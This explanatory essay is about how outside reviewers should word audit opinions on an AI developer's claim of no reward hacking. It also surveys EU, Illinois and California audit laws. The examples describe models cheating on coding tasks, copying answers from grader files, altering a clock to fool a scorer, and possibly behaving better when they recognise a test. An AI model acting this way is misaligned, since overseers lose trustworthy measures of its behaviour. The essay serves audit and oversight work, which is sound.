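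Under ISA 705, an auditor who can't get important evidence gives a qualified opinion, which excludes the affected part, or declines to give an opinion. The auditor gives an adverse opinion only after finding serious and widespread misstatements. Similarly, a reviewer who is refused logs can report that no conclusion was possible without them, but not that the logs would have revealed misconduct.

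### Four opinions on one claim

Suppose a developer publishes a report on 2 November 2026 claiming that version 2.1 of its model does not cheat on coding tasks, where cheating means reward hacking. In October, it ran the model five times on each of 200 tasks, with one scaffold, and found no cheating in the 1,000 runs. The claim would be surprising, since AISI found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the developer's search could have missed cases.

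A reviewer who has read only the public report can do little more than attribute the finding to the developer:

> The developer reports that it found no cheating by version 2.1 in 1,000 runs on 200 coding tasks in October 2026. We read only its public report of 2 November. We did not see the transcripts, the method used to detect cheating or any discarded runs, so we give no opinion on whether the finding is correct. This statement no longer applies if the developer corrects its report or replaces version 2.1.

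Suppose the developer sends 940 transcripts. The reviewer searches them with an AI reader, has people check every flag, and finds no cheating. The reviewer also plants 50 known examples of cheating to measure the AI reader's sensitivity, and it flags 40 of them.

> We searched 940 transcripts that the developer attributes to version 2.1 and found no cheating. Our search caught 40 of the 50 examples we planted. We did not receive transcripts for the other 60 of the 1,000 runs and could not confirm that the 940 were unaltered, so we give no cheating rate for the full set. This finding does not cover later versions, and it is not reliable if the developer corrects or withdraws the transcripts.

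If the model cheated in all 60 missing runs, the rate would be at least 6%. The reviewer asks for those runs, and the developer supplies them. The total now matches the launch records and the cloud provider's bill, and the files match hashes that an outside witness received during the test. The reviewer searches again and still finds no cheating.

> We searched the transcripts of all 1,000 recorded runs of version 2.1 on these tasks in October 2026 and found no cheating. We estimate that, with this scaffold, the model cheats in fewer than about 2% of runs on tasks of this kind (95% confidence). The transcripts match hashes that an outside witness received during the test. We did not run the model or see records of real use, and we assume that recognising the test did not make the model behave better. The estimate lapses on 30 April 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the model, the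 scaffold or the standing instructions.

The 2% comes from the bound for an empty search, 3 / (200 × 0.8). It is calculated per task because both the cheating and the AI reader's misses may depend on the task. The estimate assumes the 200 tasks are a fair sample of their kind.

The developer could still have invented transcripts before logging them or used a different model, so the reviewer picks 20 of the tasks at random and runs the model five times on each.

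> We searched the transcripts of all 1,000 recorded runs of version 2.1 in October 2026. On 1 December we did 100 runs of our own on 20 of the 200 tasks, using the copy of version 2.1 that the developer supplied. We found no cheating in either set. The success rates in our runs were consistent with the original ones, which supports the developer's account of the test. Our estimate of the cheating rate on tasks of this kind remains below about 2%. We did not use other scaffolds, try to provoke cheating or see records of real use, and the model may have recognised the test. The estimate lapses after any of the same changes as before, and on 30 April 2027 at the latest.

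The re-runs make it less likely that the developer invented records on a large scale, but they barely affect the 2% estimate because they reuse the same tasks. Even this reviewer can't confirm the developer's claim as written, because "does not cheat" means a rate of zero on every coding task.

Refuting the claim would have taken much less work. If one genuine transcript among the first 940 had shown version 2.1 copying the expected answers from the grader's files, the reviewer could have written that the claim was false without waiting for the missing 60.

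The finding about October remains true after the opinion lapses, but readers should stop using it as evidence about the current system. Brundage and colleagues want each certification to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, safety configuration and means of deployment, and to lapse when one of them changes materially. The developer will usually know about a change first, so the reviewer needs the developer to promise prompt notice. A fixed end date limits how long an outdated opinion can stay in force if the developer breaks that promise.

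These opinions would be poor templates for another review because its gaps would be different. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025), a set of sample reports on companies' sustainability claims, gives wording for only certain sections of some reports. The board's staff were concerned that full samples might encourage boilerplate.

### Wording that claims too much

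Many overstatements begin with an accurate finding that loses its conditions when somebody summarises it.

| Overstatement | What the reviewer did | Justified wording |
|---|---|---|
| The model is safe | Searched 1,000 coding transcripts for cheating and found none | We found no cheating in these runs. We did not assess other risks |
| The model never cheats | The same | We found no cases, but the rate on such tasks could be as high as about 2% |
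| The model cannot write a working exploit | Read the records of failed attempts | The model failed in these runs, with these tools and this number of attempts |
| The developer did not train the chain of thought to look harmless | Received a written answer | The developer states that it did not. We could not check this |
| Outside experts verified the results | Reviewed the test methods | Outside experts reviewed the methods but did not repeat the tests |
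| The auditor's agreement proves the developer's case | Agreed with the conclusion partly because of other evidence | We agree with the conclusion, but the developer's evidence alone would not have persuaded us |

The last correction is close to METR's position on Anthropic's argument about automated research.

"No evidence found" is informative only if the search would probably have found a problem if one existed. Brundage and colleagues illustrate AAL-1 with an auditor who, in three weeks with API access, found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. That sentence includes its limits, but a headline writer could easily drop them. AAL-1 can't support the claim without those limits, because auditors at that level may miss abilities that need sophisticated elicitation. Putting the most important limit in the same sentence as the finding makes it harder to leave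 out.

Reviewers can also claim too little. If an authentic transcript shows a model altering the clock so that a scorer records a faster time, "the model may have cheated" is too weak.

### What laws require

Laws on AI differ on whether an outside assessor can rely on documents or must see the system run. The table covers the main European and American provisions.

| Provision | What it provides for | Are documents enough? | Status in December 2026 |
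|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | The European Commission can demand documents and information about a general-purpose model | Yes | Applies since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself | No | Applies since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Annex VII | An approved body assesses certain high-risk systems | Sometimes; the body can require tests or carry them out | Duties not yet applicable |
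| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Independent outsiders evaluate models with systemic risk | No, apart from exceptions | Voluntary; published July 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor checks compliance every year | Apparently yes | Enacted; audits begin in 2028 |
| California SB 813 | The state designates organisations to assess AI risks | Depends on methods still to be settled | Enacted; state agency must act by 1 January 2028 |
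| California AB 1405 | AI auditors register with the state | The law regulates mainly the auditors | Enacted; registration rules begin in 2029 |

Under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can request information from a developer, then evaluate the model if that information is insufficient to check compliance. A careful reviewer might choose the same order. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel, without first finding the documents inadequate. It may appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A developer that supplies misleading information or refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office therefore has more reason than a reviewer who depends on a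 developer's goodwill to trust the documents it receives.

Annex VII gives the assessment of a high-risk system to a "notified body", an organisation that a government has approved for the task. The body first examines the technical documentation. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the body, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only when other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient. This procedure mainly affects biometric systems, since providers of most other high-risk systems on the Act's list can assess their own systems.

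The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Besides running their own tests, signatories commit to having qualified, independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. A signatory can comply without any outside test if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough, or if the signatory searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator.

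Illinois was the first US state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the requirement applies from 1 January 2028 to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what it publishes, but may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises.

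These provisions fit a review of documents, and the audit section doesn't mention running a model. An auditor might still argue that access to a model is reasonably necessary, because the audit covers a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and testing the model could be the only way to check some of them.

The auditor's report must describe the methods and the information reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The Act requires audits to follow generally accepted standards, but its list of what the report must contain doesn't include an assurance level or a date when the conclusion lapses. The main finding is whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act. Developers set their own risk thresholds, so one with very lenient thresholds could comply. It would therefore be wrong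 to report a finding of compliance as proof that a developer's models are safe.

California's two laws, both enacted on 9 September 2026, leave developers more choice. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a system in which a state agency designates "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing assessment methods. Working groups will help identify standards. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. BSA, a software industry association that considered the framework premature, noted that the August amendments explicitly let developers operate in California without such an assessment or audit.

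Even a recently checked summary can describe an outdated version of a law. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), marked as verified on 15 September, still described a state AI commission that legislators had removed in August.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises the companion law. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the AI audits it covers. They must avoid conflicts of interest and give the client a report with a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law. Readers can learn from such a statement who did the work and under which rules, but they need the report itself to find out whether the auditor ran the system.

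In July 2026, DLA Piper (2026) described the Illinois law as the only American AI law that required third-party audits. A draft federal bill would require large developers to hire federally licensed verification organisations, and Virginia has told its officials to study whether a similar system is feasible.
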